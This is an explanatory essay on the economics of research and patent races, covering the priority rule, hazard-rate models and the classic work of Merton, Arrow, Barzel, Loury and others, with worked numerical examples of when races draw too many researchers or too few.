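# Races to solve a recognised problem: when credit for being first draws too many researchers or too few

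## What a race for a recognised problem is, and how to tell too many researchers from too few

A race for a recognised problem is a contest in which several researchers work on a question that their field considers important, and only the first to answer it gets the reward. Economists developed most of the theory for firms racing for a patent, and later applied it to scientists racing for credit. Economists have mainly asked whether races that people enter for their own reasons attract the number of entrants, and the amount of effort, that would be best for everyone else.

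A mathematician might be working on a couple of ordinary papers when a new technique makes a famous conjecture look approachable. She can finish the papers, which will almost certainly bring her a modest amount of credit, or put them aside for a few years and try the conjecture, which will bring a great deal or none. The biologists Vale and Hyman observe that many scientists now read the same literature and see the same "reasonably evident next questions", so if she has noticed the opening, others probably have too. Whether the conjecture is worth her time depends on how many of them also try it.

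*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models this choice in terms that also fit most of the older theory. In slides for a talk the same year, Bergstrom and colleagues described the problems they had in mind as well defined, more rewarding than day-to-day work, and without a known method of solution. Their examples included how DNA encodes amino acid sequences and what causes AIDS.

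The *prize* (V) is whatever the first solver receives, whether money, a patent or recognition. The *priority rule* is the convention that only the first to publish a solution gets the credit. The philosopher Strevens (2003) points out in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that the losers get no credit, however close they were to the same discovery.

Our mathematician has to weigh two costs against the prize. The *entry cost* (F) is the time she spends learning the technique or the money she spends equipping a laboratory, and she incurs it once, at the start. The *opportunity cost* (x) is the value of the ordinary work she gives up, so it grows for as long as she races. Bergstrom and colleagues measure it per unit of *scientific capital* (h), meaning a researcher's ability and resources for the problem, so someone with twice the capital gives up twice as much ordinary work each year.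 A solution in ten years is also worth less than the same solution today. The *discount rate* is how fast value falls with delay; r stands for society's rate, and ρ for a researcher's own where the two differ.

An *equilibrium* (short for Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices in which no racer can gain by changing only their own. The *social optimum* is the entry and effort that maximise the value to society minus all costs, including the racers' own. *Over-supply* means more entry or effort in equilibrium than in the social optimum, and *under-supply* means less. A large number of teams therefore doesn't prove over-supply, since even ten may be too few for an urgent disease. Over-supply can also occur with only two teams, if the problem is a puzzle that warrants one.

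### The memoryless race

To compare the two, we need to know who is likely to win and how long a solution will take. Both follow from each racer's *hazard rate*, λ, which is the chance per unit of time that the racer solves the problem if it is still unsolved. In the model of Bergstrom and colleagues, the hazard rate is h/d, where h is the researcher's scientific capital and d is the problem's difficulty. A researcher with capital 2 who faces difficulty 10 has a hazard rate of 0.2 per year, or roughly a 0.4 percent chance of success each week.

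A race is *memoryless* if past work does not change the present hazard rate. Someone who has spent six years on the problem without solving it is then exactly as likely to solve it next year as an equally able colleague who has just started. If the hazard rate is λ, the chance that a lone racer still has no solution after t years is e^(−λt). The waiting time therefore follows an exponential distribution, the only continuous distribution that is memoryless. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) contrasts this with the human lifespan, since a newborn is far more likely to live 70 years than a 70-year-old is to live 70 more.

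Now let several racers work independently, with hazard rates λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which add up to Λ. The problem is still open after t years only if every one of them has failed, and the chance of that is e^(−λ₁t) × e^(−λ₂t) × … = e^(−Λt). So the wait for the first solution is exponential as well, at the combined rate:

expected wait = 1/Λ

As for the winner, in any short interval racer i's chance of a solution is in proportion to λᵢ, and the chance that anybody finds one is in proportion to Λ. If a solution arrives, it is therefore i's with probability λᵢ/Λ. That ratio is the same in the first week as in the ninth year, so it holds for the race as a whole:

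racer i's chance of winning = λᵢ/Λ

If two researchers have hazard rates of 0.2 and 0.1 per year, their combined rate is 0.3. The faster one wins with probability 2/3 and the slower one with probability 1/3. The mean wait for a solution is 3.3 years, compared with 5 years if the faster one worked alone and 10 if the slower one did. The wait varies widely, with half of such races ending within 2.3 years and about one in twenty lasting more than ten. The formula for each researcher's chance of winning has the same form as the one economists use for contests in general, a link that *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) traces to the first patent-race models, of 1979 and 1980.

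A memoryless race ignores what researchers learn as they work. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) gives a firm a hazard rate with two parts, one that depends on its current spending and one that depends on its accumulated knowledge. Setting the second part to zero gives the memoryless race. He shows why this can mislead with the example of a laboratory that grows bacterial cultures. A culture begun last month may yield the answer next month, so a team with many experiments in progress is ahead even if it starts no new ones. In a memoryless race no team can be ahead in this sense, so the model leaves out strategic behaviour such as giving up or catching up. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) notes that economists studying patent races have often kept the memoryless assumption anyway, because the algebra is much harder without it.

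In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) tested whether a constant rate fits 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 of them settled and 84 still open. They could not reject a constant rate of 0.01 per year for each conjecture, or an average wait of 100 years, but they did not put much weight on this result. Three other distributions fitted about as well, the number of mathematicians had grown throughout, and conjectures settled within a few years seldom become famous enough to get on such a list. The figure is also a Λ, the rate for the whole profession, which could stay steady even if individuals learn a lot, as long as tired researchers keep leaving and fresh ones keep arriving.

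A more recent count gives a rate of a similar order of magnitude. METR (2026), in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, examined 101 open problems on a list by the mathematician Ben Green and found 13 dated resolutions from 2019 to 2025. That is just under two a year for the list, or a little under 0.02 a year for each problem. Neither rate applies to the end of 2026, when AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, dates the resolution of the Riemann hypothesis to 20 November. The formulas can account for such a jump by using higher values of λ from the date the tools improve, but earlier waiting times are no longer a guide to later ones.

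### What an entrant adds and what an entrant takes

Suppose the faster of the two researchers is already at work while the slower one, the newcomer, is deciding whether to join. The figures in this example are invented. One unit is the value of a year of the newcomer's ordinary work, so the newcomer gives up 1 for each year of racing, and the faster researcher, with twice the capital, gives up 2. Entry costs each of them 1. Everyone discounts at r = 2 percent a year, so in a memoryless race a benefit that arrives with the solution is worth Λ/(Λ + r) of its full value today. The prize is 15 and the solution is also worth 15 to society, so whoever solves the problem captures all of its value.

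The newcomer's expected discounted prize is 15 × 0.1/0.32, or 4.69. Subtracting 3.13 for the ordinary work given up and 1 for entry leaves 0.56, so the newcomer joins.

For society, the prospect of a solution is worth 13.64 today if only the faster researcher works on the problem and 14.06 if both do, because the answer will probably come sooner. The newcomer adds 0.43. The other 4.26 of the newcomer's expected prize comes from the faster researcher, a transfer that benefits nobody else. Society also bears the second entry cost and a net loss of ordinary work of 0.28. This loss is small because the faster researcher returns to ordinary work earlier, which nearly makes up for the newcomer's absence. Overall, the newcomer's entry leaves society worse off by 0.86. This is over-supply, and it happens even though the prize is no bigger than the solution deserves.

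The result does not depend on the exponential distribution. In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) lets each of a fixed number of identical firms choose any probability distribution over the date of its breakthrough, with costs that rise as success becomes more likely and earlier. A firm values the whole prize, while a planner values only the time gained over what the rivals would have achieved anyway. Whitmeyer proves that a firm in equilibrium is at least as likely to have succeeded by any given date as the planner would want. Discovery comes too early, meaning that the last bit of speed costs more than it is worth. But the planner in this model counts the winner's prize as the entire benefit of the discovery, which is false for most important problems.

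If the solution is instead worth 100 to society and the prize is only 12, the newcomer's expected prize falls to 3.75. That does not cover the newcomer's costs of 4.13, so the newcomer stays out. Yet entry would have brought society a gain of 2.84 at a cost of 1.28, so there are now too few researchers. Most of the newcomer's expected prize would still have come at the faster researcher's expense, but the time saved is now valuable enough to outweigh everything else, and the newcomer would receive hardly any of that value.

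With these rates and costs, the newcomer joins whenever the prize is above 13.2, and society benefits from the newcomer joining whenever the solution is worth more than about 45. Too many researchers race when the prize is above its threshold but the solution's value is below its own, and too few race when the reverse is true. A prize of 14 for a solution worth 50 leads the newcomer to join, which is the right decision for society, even though the solver receives only 28% of the value. Paying solvers the full value would remove the reason too few researchers join, but it would not solve the whole problem because it would not weaken the incentive to take chances of winning from rivals.

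Researchers who publish a solution probably capture little of its value. Published knowledge is what economists call a public good, which even competitors are free to use, as Scientific American explains. For company research, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2005) followed American firms from 1981 to 2001 and separated the benefit that one firm's research brings to others working on similar technology from the harm it does to rivals selling similar products. They found both effects, and the net return to society was several times the return to the firm. This is decent evidence that, on average, the value firms don't capture outweighs the harm to rivals. It is weaker evidence about famous problems, because most company research is not a race for a single answer, and fame both raises the prize and draws in rivals.

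Private and social costs and benefits can differ in other ways. Bergstrom and colleagues allow for problems that bring prestige within a field but do little for anyone outside it, so the prize may be too large for the value of the solution. They also note that the public bears part of the entry cost when it funds the research. A scientist whose grant pays for the new equipment has less reason to ask whether a second laboratory needs it.

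### How many racers, and how hard each one works

So far each researcher's hazard rate has been fixed, and the only decision has been whether to join. In practice racers also choose their *effort*, the spending (z) that raises the hazard rate. Either decision can be wrong even when the other is right. IPdigIT (2014), a blog on innovation, quotes a 2002 passage in which Nelson and colleagues warn that firms in a patent race may invest faster than is best for society, and that too many of them may pursue the same invention.

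Suppose two researchers have hazard rates of 0.1 and 0.2 a year, and the slower one doubles their rate by hiring assistants. The slower researcher's chance of winning rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the mean wait for a solution falls from 3.3 years to 2.5. The faster researcher now has a motive to respond. If they double their rate too, to 0.4, the mean wait falls to 1.7 years, but the chances of winning return to 1/3 and 2/3, even though both researchers spent more partly to improve their own. Society gets its answer 1.7 years sooner on average, and whether the extra effort was excessive depends on whether the time saved was worth the spending, as it might easily be for a vaccine.

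The number of racers matters too, because each one pays the entry cost again. Three researchers with hazard rates of 0.1 produce the same expected wait as one researcher with a rate of 0.3, but they need three sets of equipment and must each learn the technique. Tripling one person's hazard rate, however, may cost far more than three times as much, because working hours are limited and the best assistants are soon taken. The social optimum balances these costs, so it consists of a number of racers and an effort for each. A field can have too many researchers and too little effort from each of them. Whitmeyer's model fixes the number of firms, so all of the excess in it is in effort. The patent-race models of 1979 to 1982 let firms choose how much to invest, but a model in which unequal scientists can decline to race did not appear until 2016.

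## 1957 to 1971: The first arguments for too little research and for too much

Companies race for patents to make money, but it is less obvious why a scientist should race for a result that earns nothing and that anyone may use once it is published. The sociologist Robert Merton took up this question in *Priorities in scientific discovery* (1957), which reviewed three centuries of quarrels over who had discovered what first. He attributed the quarrels to the way science as an institution rewards originality. A scientist who publishes a discovery gives it away and keeps only the recognition for having made it. He didn't think vanity could explain the quarrels, because otherwise modest people fought too, and friends and countrymen with nothing to gain joined in.

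*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) includes Freud as a case. Merton and Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Freud took an interest in questions of priority, although his biographer wrote that they merely bored him. In the 1880s Freud broke off his research on cocaine to visit his fiancée, and came back to find that his friend Carl Koller had done the decisive experiment on its use as a local anaesthetic for the eye. He was still explaining this in print in 1925, when he added that he bore his fiancée no grudge. Stories like this come from people famous enough to have biographers, but Merton also cited a survey of eminent American scientists, who named rivalry as the spur to their work more often than anything except curiosity. He blamed the reward system for scientists' secrecy early in their research and for papers rushed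 out to stake a claim.

A prize for being first creates a race only if somebody else could get there first. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, treated these *multiples* as the normal case. One of his arguments, which Brooke counts among the more plausible, is that scientists worry about priority because they know that others are close behind. Many discoveries that seem to have one discoverer would then be multiples that a rival abandoned on being beaten. This may well be true, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because a discovery with one discoverer also counts in its favour. The lists show that rivals often work on the same problem, but they don't show what proportion of problems have rivals, because nobody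 had listed the problems on which one person worked alone.

By the early 1960s, people who allocated research funds were worried about "wasteful duplication". Merton objected that when several researchers independently make the same discovery, we see only those who succeeded and usually don't know how many others tried and failed. A problem may stay unsolved if a funder allows only one grant for it.

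To illustrate his point with invented figures, suppose five teams work independently and each has a 20 percent chance of solving a problem during a grant period. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. That leaves a 33 percent chance that they all fail, compared with 80 percent for a single team. There is also a 26 percent chance that two or more succeed, which will look like waste afterwards. So a field can produce many multiples and still have too few researchers.

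Merton wanted to know how many independent attempts it takes before one more would hardly raise the chance of a solution, and he admitted that he had barely formulated the problem. In the example, the second team adds 16 percentage points and the tenth adds less than 3. Deciding where to stop also requires knowing the value of the solution and the cost of a team, which his question leaves out. The teams must also be statistically independent, because five teams that all rely on the same technique are no better than one if it doesn't work.

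### Too little: the value an inventor cannot capture

Merton worried that funders might pay for too few attempts. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that private firms would also pay for too few, because of the properties of information as a product.

Research is risky, and a firm can't easily insure itself against failure, because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. Information also costs the same to produce however many people use it, so it does the most good when it is free, but then its producer earns nothing. Even a producer who charges for information can't charge everyone who benefits. Arrow's example is a metal that, after elaborate tests, turns out to resist high heat. A patent might make users of the metal pay for that knowledge. But a second inventor may read the result and test chemically related metals, and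 then that inventor and everyone who profits from the later discoveries owe the first inventor something too. Patent law would have to be impossibly complicated to make them all pay. Arrow expected the shortfall in research to be worst in basic research, whose results are useful mainly as a starting point for more research.

He then set these difficulties aside and assumed that the inventor has a perfect patent. The invention lowers the cost of making a product in a competitive industry, and the inventor is free to set the royalty. Since firms can always go back to the old method, the royalty can't exceed the saving.

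Suppose buyers take 100 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 60 to make by the old method. An invention that lowers the cost to 50 earns the inventor a royalty of 10 on 40 units, or 400. If the method were free, the price would fall to 50 and society would gain 450. A bigger invention, which lowers the cost to 10, would be worth 3,250 to society if it were free. The inventor would earn at most 2,025 from it, by charging a royalty of 45. So the inventor captures 89 percent of the value of the small invention but only 62 percent of the value of the big one. Arrow tentatively described this kind of gap as a bias against major inventions. He proved that in this model the inventor's reward never exceeds the social benefit, and he concluded that the government, or some other body that doesn't depend on profit, needs to finance research.

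The proof has only one inventor in it, so it leaves out what an entrant takes from rivals.

### Too early: an opportunity that nobody owns

Economists already knew that rival research could be wasteful, and Machlup discussed it briefly in his review of the patent system. Barzel (1968), in *Optimal timing of innovations*, applied the argument to when an innovation happens. Suppose an innovation would bring a benefit of b a year, and b grows at rate g because the market is growing. The innovator pays a one-time cost C on the day of the innovation, and the discount rate r is higher than g. Suppose also that the innovator captures the entire benefit, so that Arrow's difficulty doesn't arise.

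A planner who controls the opportunity has to pick a date. Waiting one more year loses that year's benefit, b, but it also postpones the expense, which saves a year's interest of rC. While b is small, waiting pays. The planner therefore innovates when

b = rC

The algebra gives the same answer. At date T, all later benefits together are worth b(T)/(r − g), so the value today of innovating at T is e^(−rT) × [b(T)/(r − g) − C]. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives b(T) = rC.

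Now let anyone make the innovation, and let the first to do so keep all the later benefits. A competitor who waited for the planner's date would make a profit of gC/(r − g). Someone else could take the whole of that by moving a day earlier, and a third competitor could move the day before that. They stop undercutting one another only at the date when profit is zero, that is, when b/(r − g) = C, or

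b = (r − g)C

Since b grows at rate g, competitors move too early by

ln[r/(r − g)] / g years

With r = 10 percent, g = 5 percent and a cost of 100, the planner waits until the annual benefit b reaches 10, while competitors move when it reaches 5. At 5 percent growth, b takes 13.9 years to double, so competitors innovate 13.9 years too early. The winner pays 100 for a stream of benefits worth 100. By waiting 13.9 years, the planner would pay 100 for a stream worth 200, and that gain of 100 is worth 25 at the earlier date. Competition eliminates this gain, leaving society no better off than it would be without the innovation.

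The same thing happens in a fishery that is open to everyone. A single owner would leave the young fish to grow, but a boat that leaves them in an open fishery just lets another boat catch them, so more boats keep arriving until the catch just covers their costs. An innovation that nobody owns yet is a common resource in the same way, because if one competitor waits, the others benefit. The comparison is inexact because a fishery wastes money on surplus boats as well as on fish caught too young, while in Barzel's argument only one competitor pays C and the entire loss comes from innovating too early. Another difference is that fish breed, while a famous problem can be solved for the first time only once.

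The size of the error depends on how fast the benefit grows. In the table below, r is 10 percent and C is 100, so the planner always waits until the benefit reaches 10 a year.

| Growth of the benefit (g) | Benefit per year when competitors move | Years too early | Gain lost, valued at the competitors' date | Share of the benefit that would make competitors wait for the right date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
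| 2% | 8 | 11.2 | 8 | 80% |
| 5% | 5 | 13.9 | 25 | 50% |
| 8% | 2 | 20.1 | 54 | 20% |

The last column adds Arrow's difficulty, that the innovator may capture only a share s of the benefit. Competitors then innovate when sb = (r − g)C, which is the planner's date if s = 1 − g/r. With 5 percent growth, competitors who expect to capture half of the benefit innovate at the planner's date. They innovate too late if they expect less than half and too early if they expect more. Arrow's argument can therefore hold for some innovations and Barzel's for others.

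For most published research the share is probably well under half, which supports Arrow's argument that there is too little research, unless the benefit is growing almost as fast as the discount rate. Puzzles that bring more prestige than use may be an exception.

A lower discount rate makes the error larger. If the rate is 6 percent instead of 10, with growth still at 5 percent, the planner innovates somewhat sooner, when the benefit reaches 6 a year instead of 10. But competitors now break even at 1 a year instead of 5. The benefit takes almost 36 years to grow from 1 to 6, so they innovate that much too early. Uncertainty about future benefits and costs can give a planner a further reason to wait, since an innovator can't recover C if the market turns out worse than expected. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) and other later papers analysed this reason for waiting.

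### Private gains from knowing first

In Barzel's account, innovators profit from benefits that their innovations create. *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (Hirshleifer, 1971) argues that people can also profit from knowing something before others do, even if the knowledge creates nothing of value.

In his example, everyone has some corn now, and each person will have 200 more units next year if the weather is good or 80 if it is bad. Nobody can store corn or change what they grow, but people can trade claims to next year's corn for either kind of weather. One of them learns in secret that the weather will be good. He sells his claim to bad-weather corn, which he alone knows to be worthless, and uses the proceeds to buy another 133 units of good-weather corn. The total harvest hasn't changed, so the others lose what he gains. If everyone had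 heard the forecast at once, prices would have adjusted and each person would have kept their own 200 units. The forecast is worth nothing to the community as a whole, but each member has a reason to spend real resources on getting it first.

Unlike the weather, a discovery doesn't become known simply with time, and it can also change what people produce. Hirshleifer's argument still applies to part of the inventor's reward. Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, largely without success, to stop others from copying it. He was also the first person in a position to foresee how the gin would affect the price of cotton land and the business of cotton shippers. He could have speculated on this knowledge, though apparently he didn't. Such profits come at other people's expense, so an inventor whose patent already captured the full benefit of an invention would, by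 also speculating, earn more than the invention was worth.

Hirshleifer called his position agnostic, and claimed only that economists could no longer assume that too little research is done. He didn't conclude that there is too much, because an inventor may have little money to speculate with and the price of cotton can move for many reasons besides the invention.

A mathematician can't easily speculate on the consequences of a theorem, but the priority rule gives her a similar motive, because publishing a week before a rival decides who gets the credit and makes almost no difference to anyone else. She may also be too confident. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to stage, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who is sure his horse will win expects to gain $90, which is too little to pay for the race alone, but several owners who are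 each this confident will share the cost and hold it. Researchers who each believe they are the most likely to solve a conjecture can put in too much effort in the same way, because their estimates of their own chances may add up to well over 100 percent.

None of these arguments is a theory of a race in progress. Barzel's competitors know when they can innovate and what it will cost. They are also identical, so his argument determines the date of the innovation but not who makes it. Because C is fixed, nobody can finish sooner by spending more, and nobody has to decide how to respond when a rival does. Merton's rivals do face an uncertain outcome, but he didn't model how hard each of them would choose to work. *The timing of innovation* (Reinganum, 1989) surveys later models in which how much each firm spends, and when, depends on the expected benefits, the cost of research and the interactions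 among rivals. Glenn Loury published one of the earliest in 1979. In his model, firms pay for a higher hazard rate without knowing which of them will win.

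## 1979 to 1982: Races between equal competitors

Economists in the 1970s disagreed about whether competition is good for innovation. Antitrust policy was based on the view that more rivals serve the public better. Joseph Schumpeter had argued that firms innovate to win a temporary monopoly, so too much competition could leave them with nothing to gain. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) asked how much each of several identical firms would spend on research if only the first to succeed got a reward, and how that amount would change as more firms joined.

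In Loury's model, each firm chooses an amount z and spends all of it at the start. This spending sets the firm's hazard rate λ(z), which stays constant until some firm succeeds. The winner receives a permanent stream of income, but a single prize V gives equations of the same form.

The uncertainty matters because identical firms would have no stable amount to spend if spending bought a definite completion date, as it does for Barzel's competitors. Whenever they tied, one of them could take the whole prize by spending slightly more. Each would end up spending as much as the prize is worth for only a share of it, and would then do better to stay out. Castañeda (1993), in *Market Structure and Innovation A Survey of Patent Races*, uses a similar argument to explain why models of identical racers need discovery to depend on chance.

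### Paying at the start

To get a racer's expected payoff, we multiply the prize by the chance of winning, λ/Λ, and by Λ/(Λ + r) to discount it for the wait, and then subtract the cost:

Vλ/(Λ + r) − z

Spending a little more raises λ, which improves the racer's chance of winning and also brings the prize closer. Each racer takes the others' spending as given and stops at the point where the last dollar spent returns exactly one dollar. If λ′(z) is the extra hazard rate that this last dollar buys, the condition is

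Vλ′(z) × (Λ − λ + r)/(Λ + r)² = 1

Here Λ − λ is the combined hazard rate of the racer's rivals.

Suppose the prize is $10 million, the discount rate is r = 0.1 a year, and spending z million dollars gives a racer a hazard rate of λ = √z a year, so that quadrupling spending only doubles the hazard rate. With two racers, the equilibrium hazard rate is 1.12 each, which costs each of them $1.25 million. It falls to 1.05 each with three racers and 0.89 with five, so each racer makes less effort as rivals are added. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum 1982) explains that this is unsurprising because a new rival lowers everyone's chance of winning without making anyone's research cheaper.

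The first rival, by contrast, makes a racer work harder, since a lone racer in this example chooses a hazard rate of only 0.73. By the condition above, extra speed from rivals raises the return to a racer's own effort if the racer is faster than all rivals combined (by more than r), and lowers it otherwise. A lone racer is faster because its rivals' combined speed is zero. Once there are two or more identical racers, none is faster than the rest combined, so each newcomer reduces everyone's effort.

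Each racer slows down when more join, but the first solution still comes sooner. The mean wait is 5.4 months with two racers, 3.8 with three and 2.7 with five. Loury proves that the wait shortens provided that racers slow down only a little when a rival speeds up.

To judge whether the effort is excessive, Loury lets a planner choose the spending for a given number of racers, and assumes that the prize equals the value of the solution to society. The planner doesn't care who wins. Society's payoff is therefore VΛ/(Λ + r) minus everyone's spending, and the planner's condition is

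Vλ′(z) × r/(Λ + r)² = 1

This differs from the racer's condition only in having r where the racer's has r plus the rivals' combined hazard rate. The extra term reflects what a racer gains by taking away rivals' chances of winning. With two racers, the planner would set each one's hazard rate at 0.47 instead of 1.12, and each one's spending at 0.22 instead of 1.25. Society would then wait about 13 months on average instead of 5.4. The racers would also be better off, with a joint payoff of 8.60 compared with 7.08 in equilibrium, but neither can slow down alone without giving the other an advantage.

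A lone racer who receives the full value of the solution makes the same choice the planner would make for one racer, so the excess in Loury's model comes entirely from rivalry.

### Too many racers

Loury's last result, on how many firms enter the race, depends on how productive research is at low levels of spending. With λ = √z, the first few dollars add a lot of speed. Any number of racers can then make a profit, and a planner would also want a great many of them, each spending very little. In reality, a team that spends almost nothing achieves almost nothing. Loury allows for this by assuming an initial range in which each extra dollar is more productive than the last. He shows that free entry then brings in a finite number of firms, but more than the social optimum.

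An entry cost has much the same effect and makes the arithmetic easier. In the example, each of five racers has an expected payoff of 1.17 before the entry cost, and each of six would have 0.95. If entry costs 1, five racers join and a sixth stays out. After paying to enter, the five together have an expected gain of 0.85. A planner would admit only one racer, whose expected payoff after the entry cost is 7.26. The other four bring the solution forward by more than a year, but the racers together spend almost all of its value on competing to be first.

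With free entry, each racer may also be too small. In the example with an entry cost, a racer gets the most speed for the money at a hazard rate of 1, but each of the five stops at 0.89. Loury describes this as excess capacity. Suppose the prize is still 10 but the solution is worth 88 to society. The planner would now want two racers with hazard rates of 1, so the market's five racers at 0.89 are too many, and each does slightly too little. Castañeda says of Loury's model that the market's level of effort is too low for society. That is right here, where the planner chooses both the number of racers and their effort, but wrong if the number of racers is fixed and the prize equals the solution's value.

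### Paying until somebody wins

Loury's racers can't save anything by stopping early, because they have already spent everything. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a short reply with the same main title, changed this one assumption. Their racers pay an entry cost F at the start and then spend at a rate of z a year, but only until somebody wins. At a discount rate of r, a cost of one dollar a year that lasts until the first solution is worth 1/(Λ + r) today. The payoff is therefore

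(Vλ − z)/(Λ + r) − F

It helps to write U for the first part, (Vλ − z)/(Λ + r), which is what being in the race is worth to a racer who has already paid to enter. A racer who succeeds gains V, but the race is then over, so the racer also gives up U. The condition for the best level of spending is

λ′(z) × (V − U) = 1

Each additional rival lowers U, because the racer is less likely to win from then on. This makes winning at once more attractive compared with carrying on, so the racer spends faster, which reverses Loury's first result. Lee and Wilde list his excess-capacity result as the other one that depends on how racers pay. His conclusions that each racer spends too much and that too many racers join hold however they pay.

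The table uses the same figures as before, with no entry cost. Hazard rates are per year, and the cost is each racer's expected spending, discounted to the start of the race.

| Racers | Loury: hazard rate each | Loury: mean wait | Loury: cost each | Lee and Wilde: hazard rate each | Lee and Wilde: mean wait | Lee and Wilde: cost each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 16.5 months | 0.53 | 0.90 | 13.3 months | 0.81 |
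| 2 | 1.12 | 5.4 months | 1.25 | 3.37 | 1.8 months | 1.66 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 3.8 months | 1.09 | 4.01 | 1.0 month | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 2.7 months | 0.79 | 4.45 | 0.5 months | 0.89 |
| 2, chosen by a planner | 0.47 | 12.8 months | 0.22 | 0.66 | 9.1 months | 0.31 |

The two models disagree less than they seem to, because in both of them each racer expects to spend less in total when there are more racers. In Lee and Wilde's model, going from two racers to five raises each racer's rate of spending from 11.3 to 19.8 a year, but it shortens the race so much that each racer's expected total falls from 1.66 to 0.89. Whether "effort" rises or falls therefore depends on whether it means the rate of spending or the total.

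Overspending is even worse with flow costs. With two racers, each spends at 26 times the rate the planner would choose, compared with about 6 times in Loury's model. In equilibrium, a racer gains 6.73 by winning, the prize of 10 minus the 3.27 that staying in the race was worth. At the planner's spending rate, the race is already worth 8.68 to society, so an immediate solution adds only 1.32. With an entry cost of 1, five racers enter when the planner would choose one, as in Loury's example.

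Which model is more realistic depends on what the money buys. Castañeda recommends Loury's where research needs new laboratories or sophisticated equipment. Reinganum prefers flow costs, because firms can and would abandon a project once a rival has the patent. Much of what a mathematician spends is time, and she can stop as soon as somebody else publishes a proof, so Lee and Wilde's model fits her better. Loury's is better for a laboratory that has to build a new instrument before it can begin, unless it can sell the instrument or use it for something else. Many projects involve both kinds of cost, so theory alone can't predict whether adding a team will make the existing teams work harder.

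### When the solution is worth more than the prize

The verdict of too much effort assumes that the winner receives everything the solution is worth. If a solution is worth S to society and the prize is V, Loury's two conditions agree when

S/V = 1 + (rivals' combined hazard rate)/r

With two racers, the rival's hazard rate is 1.12, so effort would be right if S were a little more than twelve times V, or about 122 for a prize of 10. The racers would spend too much if the solution were worth less than that to society, and too little if it were worth more. The required social value is 219 with three racers and 365 with five. In Lee and Wilde's version, it is 233 with two racers.

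With the solution's value still at 10, two racers would make the right effort for a prize of 1.76 in Loury's model and 1.89 in Lee and Wilde's. Both prizes are less than a fifth of the solution's value.

These multiples are high because the race is fast. At a discount rate of 10 percent, little is lost if a solution arrives in thirteen months instead of five. If the problem is so hard that a rival would need fifty years on average (a hazard rate of 0.02), and the discount rate is 2 percent, the amount of effort is right when the solution is worth only twice the prize. So racers are most likely to put too much effort into problems they will soon solve anyway, and a hard problem can easily get too little effort even if several people work on it.

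The discount rate affects the planner's choice more than the racers'. If it falls from 10 to 2 percent in Loury's original example, the two racers hardly change their behaviour. Each still chooses a hazard rate of 1.12 because of the danger of losing. The planner becomes more willing to wait and wants a rate of only 0.29 instead of 0.47. The same race is therefore more wasteful for a more patient society. At 2 percent, the solution would have to be worth 57 times the prize to justify the racers' effort.

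The multiple is smaller in a slower race with published figures. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, analyses a two-firm race with flow costs, a discount rate of 5 percent and a mean wait of three years. Each firm's hazard rate is 0.167 in equilibrium, but 0.085 would maximise their joint payoff. Applying the planner's condition to his figures shows that the equilibrium effort would be right if the solution were worth about three times the prize.

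Doraszelski cites case studies by Mansfield and colleagues of 17 industrial innovations, in which the median return was 56 percent a year to society and 25 percent to the firm. If we treat each return as a steady income from the same investment, society's benefit is a little more than twice the firm's. That is less than the threefold benefit needed to justify the effort in his example, though it would be enough in a slower race. The sample is small, and the innovations were not chosen to represent famous problems. Doraszelski also gives reasons why the social value could be less than the private value, such as firms taking out patents around an invention mainly to keep competitors away. For a published theorem, the social value could be far more than three times the private value, or less than the private value if the theorem has prestige but no uses.

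### When the losers get something

In all of these examples the losers get nothing, but Reinganum considers what happens if they can imitate the winner. Each firm in her model builds up knowledge over time, and its hazard rate at any moment is proportional to how fast it is learning. Learning twice as fast costs four times as much. The first firm to succeed receives a reward, and the others can immediately copy the winner for free and receive a smaller or possibly equal reward.

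Like Lee and Wilde, she finds that more rivals make each firm work harder if the patent is perfect, so that imitators get nothing. The higher the imitators' reward, the less effort each firm makes. In one of her examples, imitators earn as much as the innovator, and all the firms then compete in the same market. Each firm's reward is 44 percent of the value of a patent if there are two firms, but only 11 percent if there are five, so each additional rival reduces effort instead of increasing it. Research doesn't stop, because a firm that waits for others to succeed may wait forever.

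In Doraszelski's two-firm example, free imitation leads to too little research. If both firms receive the full reward when either succeeds, each chooses a hazard rate of 0.073, although 0.129 would be best for them jointly, because each ignores the benefit of its research to its rival. He also proves a general rule for this model, assuming that the winner's and loser's rewards add up to the social value. Firms do too much research if the loser's reward is less than the value of still being in the race, so that a rival's success makes them worse off. They do too little if the loser's reward is more than that value, so that a rival's success makes them better off.

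A consolation prize can therefore correct the excess. In Doraszelski's example, the solution is worth 0.23 to society, and giving all of it to the winner leads to too much effort. Giving the winner 0.158 and the loser 0.073 produces the planner's level of effort. Giving the winner 0.112 and the loser nothing has the same effect, but each firm's expected payoff is then only 0.027, compared with 0.073 when the loser is paid. A prize designer can thus slow the race without making it unattractive to enter. The designer would need to know the firms' costs and the solution's value to set the right amounts, and these are hard to estimate for an unsolved problem.

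Reinganum's main technical advance was to let firms change their effort during the race. Loury's firms choose their effort only once, and in effect so do Lee and Wilde's. Reinganum's firms can choose a different effort for every date and every amount of knowledge that they and their rivals have accumulated. She finds that effort rises over time. Because the race is memoryless, effort depends only on the date and not on anyone's accumulated knowledge.

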